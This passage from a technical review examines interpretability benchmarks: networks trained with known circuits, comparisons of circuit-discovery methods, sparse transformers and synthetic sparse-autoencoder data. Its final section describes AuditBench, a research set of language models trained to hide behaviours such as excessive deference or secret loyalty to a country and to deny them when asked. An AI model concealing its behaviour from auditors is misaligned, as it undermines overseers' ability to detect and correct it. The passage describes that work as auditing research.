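A benchmark could adopt this view by scoring predictions about interventions instead of agreement with a stored algorithm. The two descriptions of the marks in frac_prevs would then get the same score, while the two explanations of the XOR network would get different scores because only one correctly predicts what happens when $x_1$ changes. Someone would still have to choose the interventions, and that choice would determine which explanations count as equally good.

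## What a method's score on these benchmarks shows

Researchers mostly want to use interpretability methods on language models, so they need to know whether a method that does well on networks with known algorithms will also do well there.

### How five methods ranked on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-discovery methods on their 16 main networks and scored each by its AUROC over edges. The methods were ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of subnetwork probing, which learn a mask over either nodes (node SP) or edges (edge SP). ACDC and EAP-IG did best, edge SP was close behind, and EAP did worst.

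| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Node SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The effect size is the chance that ACDC's score on one random task is higher than the other method's score on another random task, so 0.5 means no difference.

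Edge SP has a lower p-value than EAP-IG but also a smaller effect size. Gupta and colleagues name a test that ignores which scores come from the same task. With 16 scores per method, that test would give p-values of about 0.7 for edge SP and 0.02 for node SP. The published p-values instead fit a paired test, which compares two methods' scores on the same task. So ACDC probably beat edge SP on most tasks, but by margins that were small compared with the differences between tasks.

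Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between EAP-IG and ACDC on 16 tasks, too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction. The result therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks.

The benchmark scores edges, but node SP returns nodes, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found if node SP had kept the nodes at both ends. This conversion puts node SP at a disadvantage. Suppose the true circuit runs from A to B to C and doesn't use the direct edge from A to C. Even if node SP finds exactly the right three nodes, the conversion adds the edge from A to C, which counts as an error. ACDC's lead over edge SP is much smaller than its clear lead over node SP, so some of the latter may come from this conversion.

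ACDC was not the best method on every task. Every method except EAP beat it on the task that checks whether each token has an odd or even number of letters. Gupta and colleagues leave the reason open.

Conmy and colleagues had earlier compared ACDC with SP, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, and could not tell which was better. Errors in those circuits could have hidden a real difference that InterpBench then revealed. Alternatively, the InterpBench networks, which were forced to implement a known algorithm, may have some property that helps ACDC or hurts SP.

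### Very small gradients

EAP and SP rely on gradients, whereas ACDC swaps a signal and measures the result. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in the SIIT networks were very small, which they suggest could explain why EAP and SP did worse than ACDC. They also suggest that the gradients may be small because they trained the networks to 100% IIA and SIIA.

On tasks with a fixed set of answers, cross-entropy was both the training loss and the loss used to run EAP. Its gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct answer. If $p$ is 0.6, the gradient is −0.4, but if $p$ is 0.9999, it is only −0.0001. Training keeps pushing $p$ higher even after every answer is right. SIIT applies the same pressure when nodes have swapped values, so $p$ gets close to 1 in those cases too.

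A simple example shows how this can mislead EAP. Suppose an edge carries a signal $x$ that is 1 on the clean input and −1 on the corrupted input, and the probability of the correct answer is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20x}}$$

Replacing the clean signal with the corrupted one lowers the probability from almost 1 to almost 0, so the edge has a large effect. EAP multiplies the change in the signal, 2, by the slope at the clean value, about 0.00000004, so its estimate is close to zero. If the probabilities were less extreme, with 2 in place of 20 in the formula, the true effect would be 0.76 and EAP would estimate 0.42, which is too low but large enough to notice.

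EAP-IG avoids most of this problem by sampling the slope along the way. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write its score for an edge from $u$ to $v$ as

$$(x_u - x'_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{x'_v + \frac{k}{m}(x_v - x'_v)}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted signals and $m$ is the number of points. With ten points, the number Gupta and colleagues used, the estimate in the example is 1.14, close to the true effect of almost 1. With five points it drops to 0.28, because none of them falls on the steepest part of the curve at $x = 0$. This could explain why EAP-IG did well on networks where EAP failed.

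But small gradients can't be the whole explanation. AUROC depends only on how the edges are ranked, so shrinking every EAP score by the same factor wouldn't change it. The gradients must be unevenly small, so that some true edges rank below edges that do nothing. SP is more sensitive to the overall size of the gradients because its loss adds a penalty for every part it keeps. If the task gradient is tiny, the penalty dominates and SP removes parts that matter. Gupta and colleagues tried a range of penalties, which should have corrected for some of this.

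It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from forcing. An ordinary network trained to perfect accuracy on the same task would also become nearly certain of its answers. A language model usually has several plausible next words, so it is less likely to become so certain. Separating the effect of SIIT from the effect of an easy task with one right answer would require measuring the gradients of ordinary networks trained on the same tasks. Gupta and colleagues trained such networks for their realism tests but did not report this comparison.

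Flat gradients also occur outside forced networks. Seth and colleagues' toolkit for language models includes another variant of EAP, EAP-GP, which chooses its path between the two inputs step by step. This can help where a straight path crosses a flat region. Forced networks may therefore exaggerate a weakness that EAP already has.

A later comparison further weakens the gradient explanation. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reran all five methods on a different set of 16 SIIT networks. Using every available threshold, the median AUROCs were 0.979 for ACDC, 0.975 for EAP-IG, 0.960 for EAP, 0.855 for edge SP and 0.848 for node SP. ACDC and EAP-IG led again, but EAP rose from last to third. If training to near-perfect IIA and SIIA were enough to make EAP fail, EAP should have done badly on these networks too.

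### Comparing forced networks with language models

*MIB* tests many of the same methods on an SIIT network and on four pretrained language models, so readers can check whether the methods' rankings on the SIIT network carry over to the language models. The SIIT network performs IOI. The language models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, and their tasks also include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

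The SIIT network has an answer key, so MIB uses AUROC there. The language models don't, so MIB measures how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges, the circuit–model distance is

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A CMD of 0 is best. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. If the circuits don't work at all until they contain more than half of the edges, the area is 0.5 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, so the CMD is 0.75. Randomly chosen edges also score 0.75 on GPT-2.

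The table shows the results for IOI. "Corrupted", "mean" and "optimised" describe the values that replace the removed signals. One version of EAP-IG averages gradients over changes to the input, and the other over changes to the internal activations.

| Method | SIIT network, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
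| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimised | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learns a mask over edges) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, corrupted | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes (compares vectors, no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
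| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Edge activation patching (swaps every edge in turn) | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

EAP-IG with activations does well in all three columns. EAP-IG with inputs does best overall on MIB's language models, but it scores lower than all three versions of EAP on the SIIT network.

A rank correlation can summarise the agreement. It is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on two networks and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The following values come from the table, leaving out random edges.

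| Networks compared | All ten methods | Without edge activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| SIIT network and GPT-2 small | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| SIIT network and Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

When all ten methods are included, their ranking on the SIIT network is closer to their ranking on Qwen than the GPT-2 ranking is. Without edge activation patching, the rankings on the two language models are very similar, and the SIIT ranking is much less similar to either. Removing one method can change the conclusion this much because there are few methods and only one SIIT network. Random edges scored 0.44 on that network instead of the expected 0.5, even after averaging three runs, so a gap of a few hundredths between two methods may mean little.

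Edge activation patching gave the most puzzling results. It measures the effect of every edge exactly, while EAP only approximates it, yet it did worse than chance on the SIIT network and better than any other method on GPT-2. MIB suggests that it may have done poorly because it is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, and because it tests edges separately when their effects can depend on each other. Neither reason fully explains its SIIT score of 0.28, which means that most true edges ranked below most false ones. That would happen if, for instance, true edges often had negative effects and the method ranked edges from most positive to most negative.

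Some of the disagreement comes from comparing two kinds of score, CMD and AUROC. CMD is biased towards methods that use the same replacement values as the test, which come from the corrupted input. On GPT-2, EAP's CMD was 0.03 with these values and 0.29 with means. AUROC has no such bias, and on the SIIT network EAP did slightly better with means. So EAP with means may be good at finding true edges but poorly matched to the CMD test.

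*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* shows that a method's ranking can depend on the type of score, even on the same networks. On its 16 test networks, node SP was the worst method at finding the listed edges, with an average precision of 0.35 against 0.49 for EAP. But its circuits reproduced the networks' behaviour better than EAP's, with a CMD of 0.14 against 0.17. Finding out how much of the disagreement in the table comes from the networks would also require CMD scores on MIB's SIIT network.

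MIB's table of these scores does not include ACDC, so it can't show whether ACDC's lead on InterpBench extends to language models. ACDC tests edges one at a time, which becomes very slow on large models. Researchers may be unable to use the method with the best InterpBench score on a model with billions of parameters.

### New methods without an answer key

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. Three teams entered eight circuit-discovery methods. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another removed edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

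The new methods often matched or beat the earlier ones on the language models, but the results table lists no scores for them on the SIIT network. The competition therefore shows which methods find circuits that behave like the model, but not whether any of the new methods is better at finding a known circuit.

Results on one language model may not carry over to another. The path-scoring method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, not far from the 0.72 for random edges. The method that removed unstable edges did very well on most tasks but had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where EAP had 0.09. A poor match between InterpBench and one language model is therefore not enough to show that forcing the algorithm is the problem.

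MIB's second score for language models, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under $f(k)$ itself, so it is higher for circuits that do the task more strongly. The best entry on GPT-2 scored 2.43, which means that, on average over sizes, its circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the whole model did. A circuit can achieve this by leaving out components that work against the right answer. Those components are part of what the model computes, and a complete answer key would list them, so a method can raise its CPR by leaving out part of the mechanism.

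### Training a method on the benchmark

Most circuit-discovery methods start from scratch on each network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* instead uses networks with known circuits to train a method called Graph Circuit Learning (GCL). For each edge of a transformer, GCL receives the gradients and the signals on the clean and corrupted inputs. GCL is a graph neural network, so it passes information between connected edges before predicting whether each one belongs to the circuit.

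The study trained GCL on 25 SIIT networks and tested it on 16 others. Networks with matching programs or circuits stayed on the same side of the split, so GCL could not succeed by recognising a circuit it had seen in training. The median AUROC on the test networks was 0.946. It was 0.926 when GCL passed no information between edges, so GCL could identify most true edges from their own signals and gradients. The study also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks, and fitted it to each test network separately without using the answer key. Its median was 0.950, but EAP-IG had the highest median.

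That ranking depends on how the study calculates AUROC. Its main results follow MIB in using only ten circuit sizes. Suppose a network has 100 edges, six of them true, and a method ranks three true edges first, then 17 false ones, then the other three true edges. The AUROC is 0.91 if calculated with every possible threshold, but 0.84 with the ten sizes, because none of them falls between 20 and 50 edges and so the curve doesn't show how soon after 20 the last three true edges appear. When the study used every available threshold, ACDC moved into first place and PGExplainer fell from 0.950 to 0.887.

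A method can also have a high AUROC and still return a poor circuit. In the median test network, only 5.7% of the edges belong to the circuit. In a network with 15 true edges out of 262, an AUROC of 0.946 means that about 13 false edges rank above a typical true one. When the study limited each method to circuits no larger than the true one, GCL's median precision was 0.53, so nearly half of the edges it returned were wrong. ACDC's was 0.71, although its AUROC at the ten sizes was slightly lower than GCL's.

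Even within the benchmark, rankings on the training networks did not always match rankings on the test networks. The study compared 46 versions of GCL by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on some of the 25 training networks and tests on the rest. Among the versions that worked directly on the graph of components, the one with the best cross-validation score, 0.931, had the worst median score on the 16 test networks, 0.816. The 25 training networks fall into only seven related groups, so a version can score well in cross-validation by suiting a few kinds of circuit.

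GCL's score is also weak evidence about networks trained without a forced circuit, because SIIT may leave patterns that GCL can learn. For example, the strictness loss leaves some nodes outside the circuit with unusually small outputs. A method trained on such networks could learn to exclude nodes with small outputs, which would work on other SIIT networks but fail on a language model whose unimportant nodes have outputs as large as the rest. The study limits its conclusions to networks with forced circuits and suggests testing larger, real models next.

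### Programs that drop out

To get more training data, the same study tried to build SIIT networks for 30 more programs from TracrBench. It kept eight, dropping 21 because the trained network did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs and one because the program did not compile in time.

The check is necessary because a network that gives wrong answers isn't running its program. But it limits the benchmark to programs that SIIT can teach to a small transformer, and these may have circuits that are easier to find.

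Suppose method A scores 0.95 on the eight surviving programs and would score 0.60 on the other 22, while method B would score 0.90 on all of them. The benchmark ranks A first, although A would average 0.69 over all 30 programs and B would average 0.90. No one can measure either method's scores on the other 22 programs, because the networks needed to do so don't exist.

The selection could also make the benchmark more realistic in one respect, because a program that gradient descent can't learn even with SIIT's help is unlikely to appear in an ordinary network. But SIIT can also fail because the alignment is awkward, the network is too small or training stops too early. An algorithm excluded for one of these reasons might still be common in language models.

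InterpBench leans towards simple tasks. More than half of the 69 networks that Gupta and colleagues added later apply a fixed function to each element separately, such as adding 1, cubing or taking the sine. An MLP can do this without attention heads, so a method can find the circuit without tracing information between positions. An average over the whole benchmark gives these tasks a lot of weight.

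Builders could reduce the problem by publishing the programs that failed, along with their length and the number of components in their compiled circuits. If methods do worse on the longer programs among those that remain, their average scores are probably too high for the full set. Builders could also report a separate score for each group of networks that share a circuit, so that dozens of near-copies do not count as independent successes.

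### Is the benchmark a minimum bar?

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis". They argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in its networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. By this argument, doing well on the benchmark is a minimum requirement for a good method, because the networks are so easy.

The networks are probably easy test cases, because they are tiny, each performs a single task, and their circuits are far more concentrated than the ones people have found in GPT-2. The largest test network in the graph-learning study has 1,520 edges, about a twentieth of the number in GPT-2 small.

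But this argument holds only if the forced network is at least as easy as the language model in every respect that affects the method. If it is harder in even one respect, a method can fail on the benchmark and still work on the language model. A small network can still be harder, because size is only one of the properties that matter.

The premise can fail for methods that use gradients. If the networks in InterpBench have flatter gradients than language models, they are harder for EAP, no matter how few edges they have. EAP did worst on the 16 main networks, but in MIB, EAP with corrupted values matched the best CMD on IOI in Llama (0.01). This score doesn't prove that EAP found the true circuit, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a method that fails on InterpBench can't give faithful results on a large model.

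Edge activation patching is another apparent counterexample, because it failed on MIB's SIIT network but did best on GPT-2. Its poor result on Qwen fits the minimum-bar argument better. At most, these results show that a method can fail the benchmark and still succeed elsewhere.

The premise also fails when a method relies on something that only ordinary training on a large, varied task produces. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are designed to find many features that are each active only occasionally, and the networks in InterpBench have too few. A poor score on a small sorting network would show that the network lacks enough of these features.

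The same could happen to a method that identifies unimportant heads by how they behave in language models. Suppose such heads usually put most of their attention on the first token, and the method uses this pattern to rule them out. Nothing in SIIT training pushes unimportant heads toward this pattern, so the method would fail on InterpBench, even though its assumption could still be correct for language models.

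Other methods need natural text. The toolkit of Seth and colleagues can create a corrupted input by replacing one named person or place with another. It cannot do this with the input x, a, x, which names no person or place. A researcher could supply corrupted inputs in another way, but the benchmark would then test only the rest of the method.

The minimum-bar argument is stronger for methods that don't rely on such properties. If a method misses components that work together because it swaps signals one at a time, it should do worse on a larger network with more backup components. Failure on a small forced network for this reason would be a good reason to expect failure on a language model too.

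### What to conclude from a fail

A method may score low because it is unreliable, because the forced network has an unusual property that makes the method fail, or because the answer key is wrong. A wrong key is a concern for the 16 main networks, because some of them lost much of their accuracy when Gupta and colleagues ablated every node outside the circuit.

Researchers can often narrow down the cause of a low score with further tests. If they suspect flat gradients, they can compare EAP's AUROC with the size of the gradients across the 16 networks. They can also replace cross-entropy with the difference between two answers' logits, which does not flatten out just because the network is certain. If EAP improves, the loss mainly caused the original score. To check the key, they can ablate an edge that the method chose and the key omits, using values from real inputs. If the network's answer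 changes, the method was right about that edge.

A failure is stronger evidence against a method when it occurs on networks built in different ways. A method that misses the same kind of component in compiled networks, SIIT networks and small, well-understood ordinary networks probably has a real weakness, because those networks are unlikely to share an artificial property that would explain the failure.

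Failing a benchmark is the strongest evidence against a method when methods that work on language models rarely fail it. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working on language models, and that 90% of the methods that work there pass the benchmark, as do 60% of those that don't. If the method fails, the chance that it works on language models drops to 20%. But if many methods that work on language models fail on forced networks, so that only 60% of them pass, a fail doesn't change the chance at all. These percentages are invented, and no one has tested enough methods to estimate the real ones.

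### What to conclude from a pass

With the first set of percentages, a pass raises the chance that the method works on language models from 50% to only 60%. Many methods that fail on language models can still pass, because the benchmark lacks most of the difficulties found in those models. For example, a pass is little evidence that a method can handle circuits spread thinly over many components, or heads that take part in hundreds of tasks.

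A pass shows that the method can recover an imposed circuit in at least some transformers. For a new method, this is useful evidence that the basic idea works and the code has no serious bug. This evidence applies only to whole heads and MLPs, not to what happens inside them.

The evidence is stronger if the method passes on longer programs, on several unrelated circuits and without training on other SIIT networks. Most of the edges it returns should also be correct when its circuit is about the same size as the true one, since GCL shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee this.

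A researcher choosing between two methods needs to know why one scored higher. ACDC's lead over node SP could reflect better search, the conversion from nodes to edges, or small gradients. Only better search would be a reason to prefer ACDC on a language model. EAP-IG is a safer choice on present evidence, because it did well on both sets of InterpBench networks and on most of MIB's language-model tasks. But MIB scores circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour, so its results don't show that EAP-IG finds the true circuits in language models.

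## Test networks with only part of the mechanism known

Compilation and SIIT require someone to choose the algorithm before training begins. Other designs fix less in advance, so a tester has only part of the correct answer to check a method against. Some restrict the form of a network's computation but let training determine the algorithm. Others supply known features without a network, and still others train a known behaviour into a language model without controlling how the model produces it.

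### Transformer Programs

Tracr turns a program into weights, whereas Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers whose weights can be converted into a program.

They made this possible by restricting every part of the network. The residual stream consists of named variables, each with its own dimensions. An attention head compares one variable at its own position with another at all positions, using a learned table of which values match. The head then copies a third variable from the closest matching position. Some heads count matches instead of copying. MLPs act as lookup tables that usually turn two variables into a new one.

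Gradient descent determines which variables each part reads and what the tables contain. It cannot adjust all-or-nothing choices directly, so training begins with mixtures, such as a head that reads 60% of one variable and 40% of another. A setting called temperature gradually pushes each mixture towards a single option. At the end, Friedman and colleagues keep the most likely option for every choice and use fixed rules to translate the result into Python.

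In one of their tasks, the input alternates between letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the network has to output the number that followed that letter earlier. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. The trained network has two heads. The earlier head writes the preceding token at each position, so it writes "a" at the position of the 1. The later head starts from the final "a", finds the position where the earlier head wrote "a", and copies the 1. The network learned this method in training, and the code describes it exactly. Two heads in language models complete "Dursley" in much the same way.

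The Python code shows where every variable is and everything each part reads. If the code has no connection between two parts, a method that reports one is wrong. But a connection in the code may have little effect on the answer, so the tester still needs ablations to decide which connections belong in the circuit.

Researchers can also have a network's exact code without knowing its algorithm. A sorting program from Friedman and colleagues is about 300 lines long and relies on many rules of thumb. At positions near the start of the sequence, one head looks for a 1, and at later positions it usually looks for a 4. Each number it finds becomes a likelier answer at that position. The best sorting network had three layers with eight heads each, although Weiss and colleagues had written a RASP solution that needs only two layers and one head. No one would have written the 300-line program by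 hand, which makes it a more realistic test than a neat sorting algorithm.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) examined larger programs for listing the values in a sequence from most to least frequent. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but one program returned 4, 4, 1. One of its heads had correctly counted four 4s. At the second output position, the rest of the program scored 3 slightly higher than 4, at 15.89 against 15.80. The count then lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 but the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program repeated the 4.

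They could explain this error step by step but did not recover the full ranking algorithm from more than 2,000 lines of code and 96 learned components. A method that describes an algorithm in a few sentences would be hard to score on this program, because the tester would first have to summarise the code correctly.

The name of the task cannot replace that summary. One of Lee and colleagues' programs, which counts how often each value occurs, got every answer right on its test sample. But when given seven copies of 4, it counted to seven internally and answered six, because no training example had required the answer seven and the program had no label for it. After they added examples with larger counts and retrained, all five networks correctly answered all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values drawn from six symbols. Such an exhaustive check is possible only on small tasks.

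The restrictions also make networks harder to train. Friedman and colleagues' networks got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of seven algorithmic tasks, but standard transformers did better on most tasks, with an accuracy gap of over 50% in the hardest setting. The restricted network was slightly better at finding names in news text. Per-token accuracy can also overstate how often a network gets the complete answer right. On frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues' best baseline got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of complete answers.

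Turning the mixtures into single choices can greatly reduce accuracy. After 71 passes through the training data, one addition network got every digit right in 90.5% of answers, but the program extracted from it at that point did so in only 14.2%. The code describes the finished, discrete network, so testers have to use that network. EAP can't be tested fairly on it because all-or-nothing choices, much like the attention in compiled networks, leave EAP no useful gradient.

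### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the number of connections instead of the operations. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Gradient descent determined which weights stayed nonzero and what they computed.

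The circuits in these networks are much finer-grained than those in InterpBench. A node is a single neuron or channel that carries one number, and an edge is one non-zero weight. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the network must choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at a chosen level when they mean-ablated all the others. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network (one without the restriction) that predicted code equally well.

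The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the type of closing mark.

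In a circuit for nested lists, one head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a later head closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did, even with no parts removed. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the circuit than a good fit on the examples used to find it.

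The restriction itself guarantees only the zero weights in the mechanism. Two nodes joined by a zero weight cannot affect each other through that weight. The rest of what is known about the mechanism comes from the search and from about a day of a researcher's work on each of the three circuits examined by hand. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces the value of a supposedly irrelevant node with any value the node takes on the training data. Treating these circuits as the known mechanism would therefore have the same problem as using hand-found circuits in GPT-2.

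It would also favour subnetwork probing. Gao and colleagues found their circuits in a similar way, by learning a mask with gradient descent, so both searches may miss the same nodes.

The choice of ablation also affects the key. In one task, the network must determine whether a variable contains a set or a string, and both prompts in each test pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations within a pair leaves the name unchanged, so it misses the nodes that carry the name to the end of the prompt. Gao and colleagues prefer mean ablation partly because it detects these nodes. Swapping in activations from a prompt with a different name should detect them too, so the failure is a reason to choose source inputs carefully rather than to give up interchange interventions.

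Sparsity may make it possible to test methods that explain single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. But one weight can play different roles in different circuits, so an explanation that is correct for one task may be incomplete for another.

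Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of similar ability. They also found it difficult to keep the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their networks do use normalisation, unlike those in InterpBench. But the sparsity restriction is meant to reduce superposition, so a method's success on a sparse network is weak evidence that it can handle superposition in a language model.

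### Linking sparse networks to ordinary ones

Sparse networks would be more useful as test cases if ordinary, dense networks solved the same tasks in the same way. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense networks do poorly on largely the same tokens, with per-token losses that correlate about as strongly as those of two dense networks trained from different random seeds. The sparse networks' behavior therefore looks realistic, but networks with different algorithms can also do poorly on the same tokens.

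For a closer comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps called bridges between them. At each layer, a bridge converts the dense network's activations into the sparse network's and back. The researchers trained the bridges to convert accurately, and the sparse network to give the dense network's answers when a calculation starts in one network and finishes in the other.

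They then used the bridges to transfer changes from the sparse network to the dense one. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, they moved the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark towards its value for a single-quoted string. When they converted this change and applied it to the dense network, the probability of a closing single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change made the dense network more likely to predict a colon after "return True", as if the line had begun with "while", but the effect was weaker.

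These two cases suggest that the dense networks contain usable versions of the same signals. They do not show that the dense networks compute those signals in the same way, because a bridge connects only activations, not the steps that produced them. The bridges are also learned, so some of the match may come from their training, as it did with the flexible alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues.

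Congruity, the score from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, could provide another check. On IOI, it was high even between Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, so models of different sizes can still match. A high score between a sparse network and a dense one would be some evidence that a circuit carries over, but this test requires finding a circuit in the dense network first. The scores can also be puzzling. For example, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model resembled GPT-2 medium.

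### Synthetic activations with known features

A sparse autoencoder needs only activations as input, not the network that produced them, so researchers can test it on artificial vectors made from known features. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for example, used vectors with more features than dimensions, in which features from the same group were active together.

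Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much larger standard version with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They generate the activations as follows:

1. Give each feature a random direction of length 1, then adjust the directions slightly to reduce their overlap.
2. For each sample, draw which features are active. Some features are common and others very rare, and some tend to occur together.
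3. Switch off any feature whose parent is inactive. For example, "dog" can be active only if "animal" is. Features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", cannot be active together. These rules apply to 10,880 features, arranged in 128 family trees.
4. Give each active feature a strength, which averages between 4 and 5 before an adjustment for the strength of its parent.
5. Add everything up to get the activation,

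$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (0 if it is inactive) and $b$ is a constant vector. About 34 features are active in an average sample.

Researchers who know the features can catch an autoencoder that reproduces activations well but has learned the wrong features. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1), both with a strength of 5. An animal that isn't a dog gives (5, 0), and a dog gives (5, 5). An autoencoder could learn the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) and reproduce both vectors perfectly with only one active unit each. Training for sparsity favors this solution, because the true features would need two active units for a dog. But the second unit mixes "animal" with "dog", and the first stays off whenever the animal is a dog.

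SynthSAEBench detects such mistakes with two scores. The first is the average cosine similarity between the autoencoder's directions and the true directions they are paired with, which is (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.85, in this example. The second, F1, measures how closely the inputs that activate each unit match those where its best-matching feature is active.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of autoencoder. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reproduce the activations using only the first part of their list of units, recovered the features best but reproduced the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their units one after another, did the opposite. When the features were represented in fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit type reproduced the activations even better but recovered fewer true features. The improvement relied on accidental overlaps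 between directions, which would be hard to establish without knowing the features.

No autoencoder had an F1 above about 0.88. Simple probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the information was available in the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gap to the autoencoders, since the features in this benchmark are linear directions. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test because an autoencoder that fails under favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a language model. As with InterpBench, this reasoning holds only if language models are no easier in any respect that matters. The benchmark's random directions could be harder than a language model's features if those features overlap in an orderly way that an autoencoder can exploit.

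### Do the rankings match those on language models?

Results on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark broadly match those on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders trained on language models. On both, Matryoshka autoencoders do well despite reproducing activations poorly, Matching Pursuit autoencoders do poorly despite reproducing them well, and two other leading types, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, are nearly equal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as evidence that results on their benchmark transfer to language models. The evidence supports transfer for large differences between types, but it is not a measured correlation between two complete rankings.

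Finer comparisons are harder to check because the tests on language models disagree with each other. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the scores in SAEBench. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for four very different autoencoders but 0.08 for four similar ones, so the scores ranked the similar ones almost independently. On several scores, a different autoencoder won in each of three repeats of the training. If nobody knows the correct ranking on language models, nobody can check whether a synthetic benchmark reproduces it.

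Two SAEBench scores also failed more basic checks. In some settings, they got worse as an autoencoder trained for longer, and one of them correlated negatively with the true quality of autoencoders on synthetic data, which Chanin measured with SynthSAEBench. Using this correlation to judge SAEBench scores is partly circular, because agreement with SAEBench is itself evidence that SynthSAEBench is realistic. The decline during training is independent evidence, because Chanin observed it on a language model.

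Several settings of the synthetic data are also guesses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the typical length of the vectors to a layer of a Pythia model, but nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they depend on one another or whether all of them are linear. The data can test autoencoders and probes but not circuit discovery, because no network computes anything from the features. The data can't test automatic labelling either, because the features have no meaning to describe.

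### Language models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can train a full-sized language model to show a chosen behaviour, which gives them something to check while keeping all the complications that small test networks lack. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some defer too readily to the user, and others oppose AI regulation or are secretly loyal to a particular country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked directly, and an auditor, which can be another AI system, has to identify it.

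The developers know which behaviour they trained for, but not how the model produces it. A model that defers too readily to the user might work out the right answer and then suppress it, or accept the user's claim without working anything out. Both would count as the same behaviour. If an interpretability tool reported a suppressed answer, AuditBench could show whether the report helped the auditor name the behaviour, but not whether the report was true.

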